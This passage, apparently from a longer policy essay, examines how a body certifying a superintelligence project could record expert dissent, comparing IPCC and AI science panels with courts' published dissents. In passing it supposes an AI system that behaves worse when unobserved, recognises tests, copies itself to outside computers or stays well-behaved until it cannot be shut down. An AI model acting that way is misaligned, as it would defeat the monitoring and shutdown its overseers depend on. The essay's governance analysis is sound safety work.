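A certifying body could avoid that deadlock because its founding law could oblige developers and dissenters to take part. If ministers had already set the limit on risk, the body could also separate facts from policy more easily, though not completely, because someone would still have to decide whether a model's odd answer counted as deception. To apply the court's methods to A's objection, the body could have A and a majority member question each other in front of specialists from outside AI, such as statisticians and security engineers.

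### Dated predictions and a trigger for reopening

If the body overrules A and issues the certificate, it could keep the disagreement open by asking both A and the majority to file predictions with dates. Both sides would also agree on an event that would suspend the certificate and send the case back to the panel.

A might predict that before training is half finished, an outside team will catch the system behaving worse when it appears to think nobody is watching. Suppose this has a 60% chance of happening if A is right and a 2% chance if A is wrong. After two passes, the chance that A is right stands at 0.065%. The event would raise it to about 1.9%, well above the 0.33% limit, so it would make a good trigger. If training reached the halfway point without the event, the chance would fall to about 0.03%.

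In the METR question, it isn't obvious whether a model that started spare copies on rented computers would "evade being deactivated", or whether it would have to break into secure ones. Participants could also imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who expects AI to be safe may assume that a yes would mean only a harmless technicality, while someone who expects danger pictures a disaster. The body's wording should therefore specify the measurement, the threshold and the outside team that will make the ruling.

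The trigger should also take effect automatically. Participants in the FRI study were asked to imagine that AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second at least ten times as large. The median sceptic would still have put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. If reopening the case depended on persuading the people who certified the project, even disasters like these might not be enough to reopen it.

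Optimists also need triggers for review. C could predict that a costly monitoring rule would find nothing in its first year that cheaper checks had missed. If C were right, the body would have to reconsider the rule, though one year without such findings would be weak evidence that a rule against rare disasters was unnecessary.

The serious objection is that reopening the verdict may come too late. A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would give no warning, so nothing would trigger a reopening. Even if a warning came, the developer might have spent billions by then, and governments might depend on the system. Many of the sceptics in the FRI study expected society to notice dangers and respond in time, but the concerned group was much less confident, so the body can't assume there will be a warning.

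Suppose the trigger has a 50% chance of stopping a catastrophe if A is right. The risk in that case would fall from 30% to 15%. With a 5% chance that A is right, the total risk would still be about 0.8%, four times the limit. The trigger would have to work about 93% of the time to make the project acceptable without further tests. The body should therefore require the tests before it certifies, and place the triggers at early stages of training, while the system is still weak enough to shut down.

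## How the IPCC and the AI science panels write one agreed report

Once the certifying body has ruled on the example project, it has to tell ministers and the public what its panel thinks. It could publish a single text that all twenty members accept, or print the majority's view and the dissenters' views side by side. The IPCC and the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI both aim for a single text. This makes a report easier to use, but its readers might never learn that A exists.

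### The IPCC's rules on differing views

The IPCC's rules provide for dissent. The principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and later amended require everyone to try to reach consensus on a report. If they can't, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go into the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting.

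The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (1999) give the scientists more detailed duties. From the first draft onwards, lead authors should identify competing views that have significant support and the arguments for them. They must also record scientifically or technically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain at the end, the review editors must make sure that an annex describes them.

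If the authors and outside reviewers can't agree on how to correct an alleged error, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", signed by its chair, which describes the claim and leaves the matter to a later assessment. This procedure covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided, so nobody can use it to reopen a difference of opinion.

De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, add that the rules allow formal minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, but that these are rare. One reason may be that the IPCC's members are governments, which also approve the summaries. A scientist who disagrees with a chapter depends on the lead authors, whose consensus the scientist disputes, to accept that the view is valid. If the example panel worked this way, the seventeen would decide whether A's argument should be printed. A certifying body should instead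 let any member add a short statement without the majority's permission.

### How disagreement drops out of the summary

Governments accept the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, but they approve the summary line by line. The summary of a synthesis report, which combines the separate volumes, is only five to ten pages long. It has little room for competing views, and one determined government can hold up a sentence, so negotiators look for wording everyone can accept. A dispute covered fully in a chapter may therefore never reach the summary, the only part many officials read.

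The IPCC's calibrated language also reduces disagreement to a few standard terms. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. They also use fixed terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less.

Readers can look up what these words mean, which is an advantage. But "medium confidence" could mean that everyone agrees about limited evidence, or that experts disagree about good evidence. The probability terms are also too coarse for a certifying body. Risks of 0.1% and 0.9% are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is within a limit of 0.2% and the second is more than four times that limit.

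Much of the IPCC's authority comes from agreement, which also gives it a reason not to draw attention to dissent. In the foreword to its first report in 1990, the co-chair John Houghton mentioned "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate", then called the report an authoritative statement of the scientific community's views. In 2007 the IPCC promoted its Fourth Assessment with a list of numbers that began with more than 2,500 reviewers and ended with "1 report". Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, invoked 4,000 scientists in 2009 when he accused his opponents of presenting an overwhelming consensus as an open debate.

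According to De Pryck and Hulme, observers and participants disagree about what an IPCC consensus is. Some think it is the lowest common denominator, which nearly every expert could sign, and others think it covers the full range of expert opinion. The example panel would write a very different report under each view. Under the first, the report could say that the risk is above zero, but probably little else that B and C would both sign.

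### Sea-level rise in the Fourth Assessment

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up, but computer models couldn't reproduce the speed-up, and the authors did not agree on how much it might add to sea level.

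The IPCC did state the omission in its summary. It said that faster ice flow could add another 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow grew in step with temperature, and that it could not give an upper bound for sea level rise. But a reader who looked only at the main range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. The previous report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk, although the two reports treated uncertainty differently.

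James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, blamed "scientific reticence", the tendency of careful scientists to avoid talking about dangers they can't yet quantify. He gave the example of ice sheets adding one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005. If that amount doubled every decade, they would add about five metres by 2095.

Michael Oppenheimer, an IPCC author himself, and three colleagues argued more generally that consensus was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty" (quoted in De Pryck and Hulme). Governments planning sea walls need to know about unlikely but very large rises in sea level, and a search for agreement tends to leave those out.

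The search for agreement was one of several causes. In a 2012 study based on interviews and IPCC documents, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer found that new observations had undermined the earlier view of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They also found that the way the IPCC chose its authors and divided them into teams had made it harder to produce an estimate.

Later reports gave more space to the high extreme. Their dates and baselines differ slightly, so the ranges are only roughly comparable.

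| Assessment | Main range for the end of the century | Rapid loss of ice |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Left out of the range |
| Fifth, 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Partly included; a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre |
| Sixth, 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | Shown separately; a rise of nearly 2 m is possible with very high emissions (low confidence) |

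In 2021 the IPCC drew the two-metre case as a separate dashed line on a chart in its summary, so policymakers could see both the pessimistic extreme and the IPCC's low confidence in it. The low-confidence case reaches five metres only in 2150, so it does not vindicate Hansen's figure of five metres by 2095. But he was right that something important was missing, whether or not he was right about its size. The same could be true of A.

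The two-metre case is based partly on a kind of survey that consensus reports usually avoid. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer, Roger Cooke and two others asked 22 ice-sheet experts for their own estimates and weighted the answers using Cooke's method. The combined estimates gave a greater than 5% chance that the sea would rise by over two metres by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C. De Pryck and Hulme think that collecting individual judgments like this could have helped in 2007.

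A certifying body could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. Suppose its panel agrees that theft and accidents add up to a risk of 0.1%, but can't agree on the chance that the system recognises tests. If the panel reports 0.1% and states in a footnote that the figure excludes deception, ministers will compare 0.1% with their limit of 0.2% and approve the project, in effect counting the risk of deception as zero. The body should not compare a figure with the limit if it leaves out a danger that a member has identified.

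Agreed texts also tend to leave out the most optimistic views, but this matters less when the disaster is unlikely, because an estimate like C's hardly affects the panel's average.

### The arguments for and against one voice

Defenders of consensus argue that trained scientists with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. In their view, if scientists still disagree, they may not have tried hard enough to resolve their differences, or their personal values may have influenced their reasoning.

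Agreement also has practical uses. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in the public's understanding of climate science. The IPCC's agreed estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5 °C gave the policy debate a common starting point. Without an agreed text, a minister could quote whichever expert supported a decision already made.

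Experts can reach different conclusions from the same data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts one dataset and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A report that all the teams had to sign might have hidden how much the answer depended on the method each team chose.

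The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that requiring consensus can do harm, because members who want to protect the group's authority agree too soon. They thought a group's position could have authority without unanimity if the dissenters accepted that it deserved to stand as the group's position. A could write, for example, "I still put the risk at 30%, but the panel examined my argument properly." Ministers would learn more from this than from A's signature on a text that A didn't believe. If A wrote that the panel had not examined the argument properly, ministers would have a reason to delay.

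David Guston, a political scientist, wants scientific bodies to vote openly. He thinks a body that hides its disagreements and interests "beneath a cloak of consensus" is not fully democratic. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues that scientists would be more useful to politicians if they set out the broadest range of plausible interpretations. Someone would still have to decide which interpretations were plausible, and a long list of them might not inform a minister any better than a single one would.

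The body could resolve much of this dispute by separating its decision from its members' beliefs. A developer needs one verdict, but the members don't all have to believe it. If the body's authority depended on unanimity, anyone could damage it by finding a single dissenter, which is how some of the IPCC's critics argue. Critics couldn't do this if the body announced a vote of 17 to 3, because the dissent would already be public.

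### Whether visible dissent weakens a verdict

In a survey experiment with Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a small minority of sceptical scientists could considerably reduce support for environmental regulation. This is the best evidence for those who want panels to speak with one voice, since it suggests that a few dissenters can have far more influence than their numbers would justify.

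Other kinds of openness seem to damage trust less. In five experiments with more than 5,000 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) told some participants how uncertain a statistic was. This reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. The experiments concerned uncertain facts, such as unemployment figures, so they don't show how people would react to experts contradicting each other about a catastrophe.

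The public can also have good reason to withdraw support. Even a small chance that A is right puts the risk well above the majority's estimate, so people would be sensible to become more wary after reading A's dissent. They would be mistaken only if they took three dissenters among twenty for an even split, or reacted as strongly to a dissent without reasons as to one with an argument. The body can make both mistakes less likely by printing the vote next to each dissent, along with the objection and the reply from its register.

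The philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2018) argues that disagreement can make experts more believable. If they disagree openly on some questions, they are probably not just following one another, so an outsider has more reason to trust them on the questions where they agree.

Suppose a reader thinks a panel's members are equally likely to judge for themselves or to follow the chair. Suppose also that a panel of independent members has a 60% chance of disagreeing publicly about at least one finding, while a panel that follows the chair has a 5% chance. If the report shows a disagreement, the reader should raise the chance that the members are independent from 50% to 92%. If it shows none, the reader should lower that chance from 50% to 30%.

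Dellsén's argument supports only the claims the experts agree on. A's dissent makes it more believable that all twenty members mean it when they say the checks caught eighteen of the twenty secretly trained models, but it doesn't make the verdict to certify, which A disputes, any safer.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The British government commissioned the first International AI Safety Report, an interim version published in 2024 and chaired by Bengio. The government said that it deliberately included different perspectives and highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which Bengio also chaired. That edition describes some disputes, including the one over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Describing a dispute is more open than omitting it, but a statement that experts disagree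 could mean an even split or a single objector.

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN panel, which has forty members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and require members to disclose conflicts of interest. The terms contain no rules for reaching consensus, voting or recording dissent.

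In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its disclaimer says the report represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". An earlier report by the UN AI Advisory Body, *Governing AI for Humanity*, had the same sentence.

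The disclaimer is fair to the members, since nobody can claim that each of them believes every line. But readers can't tell from it which points members rejected, or how many members rejected them. If the example panel used it, ministers would not learn that one member thinks the risk is 300 times the majority's estimate.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions, and to set out competing views with the evidence for each. Virginia Dignum herself served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The panel could still adopt their suggestions before its next annual report, which is due to inform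 a UN meeting in May 2027.

The panel itself gives a good reason to do so when it warns that policymakers may not have the evidence they need about AI until it is too late to act. If the panel reported only what all forty members thought the evidence had established, it could understate a new danger, as the IPCC's sea-level range did.

Before the UN settled the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed explicit rules for disagreement. An expert committee would draft the report, and a separate advisory council would approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no single member could block a sentence. The council, meant to give the report political legitimacy, could also add dissenting footnotes and change the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote. The proposal would therefore record disagreement on the council more clearly than disagreement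 among the scientists.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's panel is closer to a certifying body because its warnings can lead to enforcement. Its sixty experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets how many members must support each step. Three members can ask the chair for a public hearing. A third of the members, or twenty, must agree before the panel can request information about a company's model. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs a majority, which is 31 members if all sixty seats are full.

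A certifying body could copy this arrangement. Asking a question does a developer much less harm than halting its project, so it makes sense to let a small minority ask. A could then obtain a document by persuading only a few colleagues, even if the majority remained confident.

The regulation does less for members who lose a vote. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal confidential information, but the regulation does not provide for dissenting opinions. If 29 members voted for an alert and 31 against, the panel would send no alert, and the regulation would not require it to publish the 29 members' reasons. Members must also keep what they learn from companies confidential, which could make it hard for them to explain their concerns elsewhere.

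The panel can add some of what is missing through its own rules of procedure, but its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has to agree to them. The regulation also requires the panel to provide for voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time on a panel of sixty, but it would count the example panel's four silent doubters as supporters, along with any member who hadn't read the proposal. A certifying body should require an explicit answer from every member on anything that affects the verdict.

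According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Those subjects would also be central to any decision about superintelligence, so a certifying body might want to cite the panel's conclusions.

A certifying body should be careful about counting the EU panel, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as three separate confirmations. Bengio has a leading role in two of them and is a member of the third. He is the only person on both the EU and UN panels, but their members also read much of the same research. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. If that evidence were wrong, all three groups could make the same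 mistake.

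## How courts publish signed dissents

A scientist who disagrees with an IPCC chapter needs the lead authors to accept that the view is valid, but a US Supreme Court justice can publish a dissent without anyone's permission. Courts have to give one ruling even when their judges disagree. Some let the public see the disagreement, and others do not.

### Four courts

English judges traditionally gave their opinions one after another, and the US Supreme Court at first did the same. John Marshall, who became chief justice in 1801, persuaded his colleagues to issue a single opinion of the Court, but they kept the right to write separately. Any justice can still publish a signed dissent without risking their job, because justices serve for life. Bumatay (2024), a federal appeals judge, asks in *The Value of Dissent* whether his more than 50 dissents help shape the law or add to the country's divisions.

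Continental European courts traditionally did not publish dissents. *Judicial Dissent* (2010) traces this partly to the codification of the law, which encouraged lawyers to believe that every legal question had one correct answer. On that view, a dissenting judge was wrong, and there was no point in publishing errors in official documents.

The EU Court of Justice still issues a single judgment in each case and doesn't reveal which judges disagreed or how many. When governments designed the court in the early 1950s, the Dutch raised the possibility of published dissents, but the others rejected it. The court got advocates general as a sort of compensation. They give a public opinion on a case before the judges decide. If the judges depart from that opinion, readers can compare two sets of reasons without learning what any one judge thought. Governments can renew the judges' six-year terms,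 so secrecy protects a judge who has ruled against their own country. Some judges also think a single judgment carries more authority.

Any judge on the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, can attach a separate opinion to a judgment if they disagree with part of it. The court's founders took this rule from the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states.

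Germany's parliament first allowed Federal Constitutional Court judges to publish signed dissents in 1970. Four years earlier, the judges had split four to four over a police search of the magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the judgment set out both groups' reasoning. Supporters of signed dissents wanted citizens to see how the court reached its decisions on contested constitutional questions. The same reform gave the judges single twelve-year terms. Most other German courts still keep their votes secret.

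### How a dissent changes the ruling

Supreme Court justices show each other their drafts, so a dissent can change the majority opinion before either is published. In a 2009 talk reposted in Sefaria's *Dissent*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that nothing is better than "an impressive dissent" for getting the majority's author to refine and clarify a draft. When she wrote the 1996 ruling that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women, Justice Antonin Scalia gave her his draft dissent early, and she later said that answering it had improved her opinion.

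Occasionally a dissent persuades enough justices to become the Court's opinion. Ginsburg estimated that this happened no more than four times a term. One of her own dissents started with two votes and ended with six.

*Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites a study of the years 1969 to 1985, which found that at least one justice changed sides before publication in about 37% of cases, usually to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, but left the majority in only 3.3% of the cases where he had first voted with it. These figures don't show whether he was persuaded or just gave way.

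A majority can also narrow its ruling to avoid a dissent. The seventeen might respond to A's draft by certifying only the first stage of training, when the system would still be weak enough to shut down.

Epstein and colleagues tried to measure how much work a dissent creates for the majority. In their sample of Supreme Court cases, the majority opinion was about 1,000 words longer when it mentioned a lone dissent. When it didn't mention the dissent, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Publishing A's dissent would therefore not guarantee a reply, and the certifying body would still need its separate duty to answer objections.

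A published dissent shows the losing side that at least one judge took its argument seriously, and later judges which step of the ruling to question. A justice who wants to draw more attention to a dissent can read it aloud. In a 2007 speech posted on the US Supreme Court's website, Justice Ginsburg explained that the Court usually summarises only the majority opinion when it announces a decision, so people notice at once when a dissenter speaks.

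Dissents can also backfire. Epstein and colleagues point out that a dissenter may exaggerate a ruling's reach to emphasise the harm, and so make the ruling more influential. In 2013 Scalia warned that the reasoning in a decision on federal marriage law would also defeat state bans on same-sex marriage, and lower courts soon quoted his dissent when they struck down those bans. If A wrote that the panel had approved every system that passes behavioural tests, the next developer could quote A.

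Learned Hand, an influential American appeals judge, thought published disagreement was disastrous. In lectures published in 1958, he said that it "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority largely depends. He argued that people who learn that the best-qualified judges are unsure may feel free to ignore the ruling if they think they can get away with it.

Hand's argument is stronger for a refusal than for a certificate. If the body refused the project and C called the danger imaginary, a developer might feel justified in continuing secretly. But ministers deciding whether to rely on a certificate should know that the experts are unsure.

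### How often judges dissent, and what it costs them

According to Epstein and colleagues, at least one justice dissented in about 62% of Supreme Court cases between 1953 and 2008. In the federal courts of appeals, where three judges usually hear a case, about 8% of published decisions had a dissent. Nine judges have more chances to disagree than three, but in Epstein and colleagues' model, the larger number of judges should only roughly double the dissent rate.

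Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to "dissent aversion", which leads judges to keep quiet about disagreements. Writing a dissent takes time, and colleagues may resent the extra work of answering it. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when somebody dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. Hard cases probably produce both long opinions and dissents, but majority opinions in cases with a dissent were still nearly 1,400 words longer after Epstein and colleagues allowed for several other differences between cases.

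Judges dissent less when they are busier. In the courts of appeals, the dissent rate was about 7% lower when the caseload per judge was 10% higher. Supreme Court justices have far fewer opinions to write and more help from clerks, and their frequent dissents don't seem to damage relations among them.

A certifying body would probably hear few cases, but its members might have other jobs. A member who disagreed would then have to give up evenings to write an opinion, while one who agreed could just sign the majority's. The body should pay dissenters for their time and lend them staff. Otherwise, members who disagree may sign the majority opinion because they are too tired to write their own, and the body may think they agree.

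Dissenting can help an appeals judge get the Supreme Court to review a case. Epstein and colleagues found that between 1986 and 1993 the Court agreed to hear 9% of the cases in which an appeals judge had dissented, compared with 1.7% of the rest. They did not control for other reasons to take a case, such as conflicts between lower courts, so the dissents may not account for the whole difference.

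### Dissents that later became law

*Supreme Court dissents' role in shaping our laws* (Boden and Slattery, 2020) quotes Ginsburg's description of a dissenter as "writing for a future age". The usual example is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that made black and white passengers travel in separate railway carriages. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that the Constitution was "color-blind" and predicted that the decision would do great harm. In 1954, 43 years after Harlan's death, the Court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

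Few dissents influence later rulings. In 1937 Justices James McReynolds and Pierce Butler dissented from a ruling that upheld Social Security pensions, which the government still pays. Epstein and colleagues studied 206 Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion and found that the Court had never cited 175 of those dissents. Judges in the same circuit had never cited 72 of 80 dissents in the courts of appeals.

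Citations are an imperfect measure of a dissent's influence. The opinion in *Brown*, for example, didn't cite Harlan's dissent. The sample also omits dissents that were never published because the majority gave way. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the law will usually get a compromise, which would mean that most published dissents come from judges who couldn't show this.

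Nobody seems to have made a full count of dissents that became law, but the number of reversals gives a rough idea. By the political scientist David Schultz's count, the Supreme Court reversed its own constitutional precedents 145 times between 1789 and 2020, while deciding more than 25,000 cases. These figures don't give a success rate for dissenters, because some of the reversed decisions had been unanimous and Congress has sometimes changed the law in line with a dissent.

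Smelcer finds in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* that later justices are more likely to cite and discuss dissents that are clear and show better legal craftsmanship. But the historian Melvin Urofsky concedes that "we cannot tell at the time" which dissents will succeed, according to a review on a Chicago-Kent College of Law blog. He also thinks that a "babble" of separate opinions weakens each of them, so a certifying body might ask members to write a joint opinion when they share a reason.

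A dissent that becomes law isn't necessarily right, either. Two justices dissented from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, and the Court adopted their conclusion in 2022. Americans still disagree about which ruling was correct. The later majority had the power to change the law, but no later panel could change whether A was right about the project.

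### The judicial trilemma

The courts that publish dissents differ in how well they protect the judges who write them. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can have at most two of the following:

- independence, meaning that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law
- accountability, meaning that governments have some check on judges, usually by deciding whether to reappoint them
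- transparency, meaning that outsiders can find out how each judge voted

Dunoff and Pollack call this the judicial trilemma. If governments can see how a judge votes and also decide whether the judge keeps the job, they can punish votes they dislike. Dunoff and Pollack argue that this arrangement threatens judges' independence, but they don't claim that judges always give in. The table also applies their reasoning to two national courts.

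| Court | Judges' terms | Individual positions public? | What is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | 6 years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | 9 years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| US Supreme Court | Life | Yes | Accountability |
| German Constitutional Court | 12 years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |

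Judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable terms. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge joined a unanimous ruling against Bulgaria, and the next year his government declined to nominate him again. Nobody can prove that the ruling was the reason, but cases like this helped persuade governments to adopt single terms, which began in 2010.

Anonymity doesn't always protect judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed only anonymous separate opinions, and its members served four-year terms that governments could renew once. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, after objecting to rulings he had helped to make. Three members decided each appeal, usually unanimously, so it was easy to hold him responsible. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* reports that Dunoff and Pollack present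 the veto as securing Chang's accountability while compromising his independence. The United States later blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals.

Some scholars think the trilemma leaves too much out. Guim suggests in *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* that shorter terms may sometimes protect independence better than longer ones, possibly because a government has less incentive to remove judges by force if it can wait a few years for them to leave. In Ecuador, one judge's actions led to the replacement of an entire Supreme Court. Single terms therefore offer little protection against a government willing to abolish the body.

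Suppose governments nominate the members of the certifying body, and A's government has promised voters that superintelligence will cure diseases. If A's vote is public and A's term is renewable, A may lose the job for saying 30%. Of the three sacrifices, I would give up the governments' power to reappoint members. Outsiders need to know who holds which view to check members' interests and track records, and governments would mainly use reappointment to punish estimates they didn't like.

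Members would still be accountable for misconduct. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights can vote by a two-thirds majority to dismiss a colleague who no longer meets the conditions of office, and the certifying body could have the same rule. Single terms also leave the problem of what members do next. Some judges at the court told Dunoff and Pollack that many of their colleagues are fairly young and will look for posts in their own countries afterwards. The body could appoint people near the end of their careers, or pay them for several years after they leave.

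If governments insisted on renewable terms for the experts, the body should publish the opinions without names. Readers might guess who wrote an opinion, but the expert's government would find it harder to prove.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

A court generally has to decide the cases it accepts. If two neighbours dispute a boundary, somebody must own the land, so a judge who is only 55% sure still has to rule. A certifying body can instead say that the evidence isn't good enough yet, so its majority can't excuse a weak answer to A by saying that it had to decide.

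Courts can also reverse their own mistakes. *Plessy* did terrible harm in the 58 years before *Brown*, but the Court was still there to correct it. If the body wrongly certifies the project and everyone dies, nobody will be left to read A's dissent and undo the decision. A dissent from a refusal is more like a judge's, because if C is right, a later panel can find C's opinion and approve the project.

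A pessimist's dissent therefore has to influence the panel before the certificate takes effect. The body should circulate every draft opinion to the whole panel, give the majority time to respond, and then hold a second secret vote. Under this arrangement, the effect on colleagues that Ginsburg described matters far more than the hope of persuading future generations.

The old continental idea that a legal question has one correct answer fits a certifying body better than it fits a court. The project is either safe or it isn't, while judges often disagree about what the law ought to protect. But the existence of one correct answer doesn't show which member is right. Publishing the competing answers lets outsiders look for the mistake.

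### What A, B and C would write

A's opinion should make it easy for others to check the argument and say what would change A's mind. It might read:

> I would not certify this project. The developer's checks missed the two most capable of the twenty secretly trained models, and the proposed system would be far more capable than either. I put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. I would reconsider if checks on models' internal workings caught 300 such models without a miss, including the most capable ones available.

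B's can be shorter, because the body has already heard B's general case:

> I would refuse this application for the reason I gave before the body accepted its first one. People can't keep control of a mind much stronger than their own. This safety case doesn't address that problem, and I have no separate objection to its tests.

In an American court, C would concur in part and dissent in part, since C agrees that the project should go ahead but not with the conditions. To write an opinion, C would have to take at least one condition and explain why it is unnecessary:

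> I would certify without the daily monitoring rule. The rule is meant to catch the system copying itself to outside computers, but the developer has already cut every connection through which it could do so. I put the risk of catastrophe at 0.001%.

The seventeen could check C's claim about the connections and, if it were true, drop the rule. Their opinion would also have to answer A's. If the four silent doubters among them found that answer weak, they could change their votes in the second ballot, and the body would know this before issuing the certificate.
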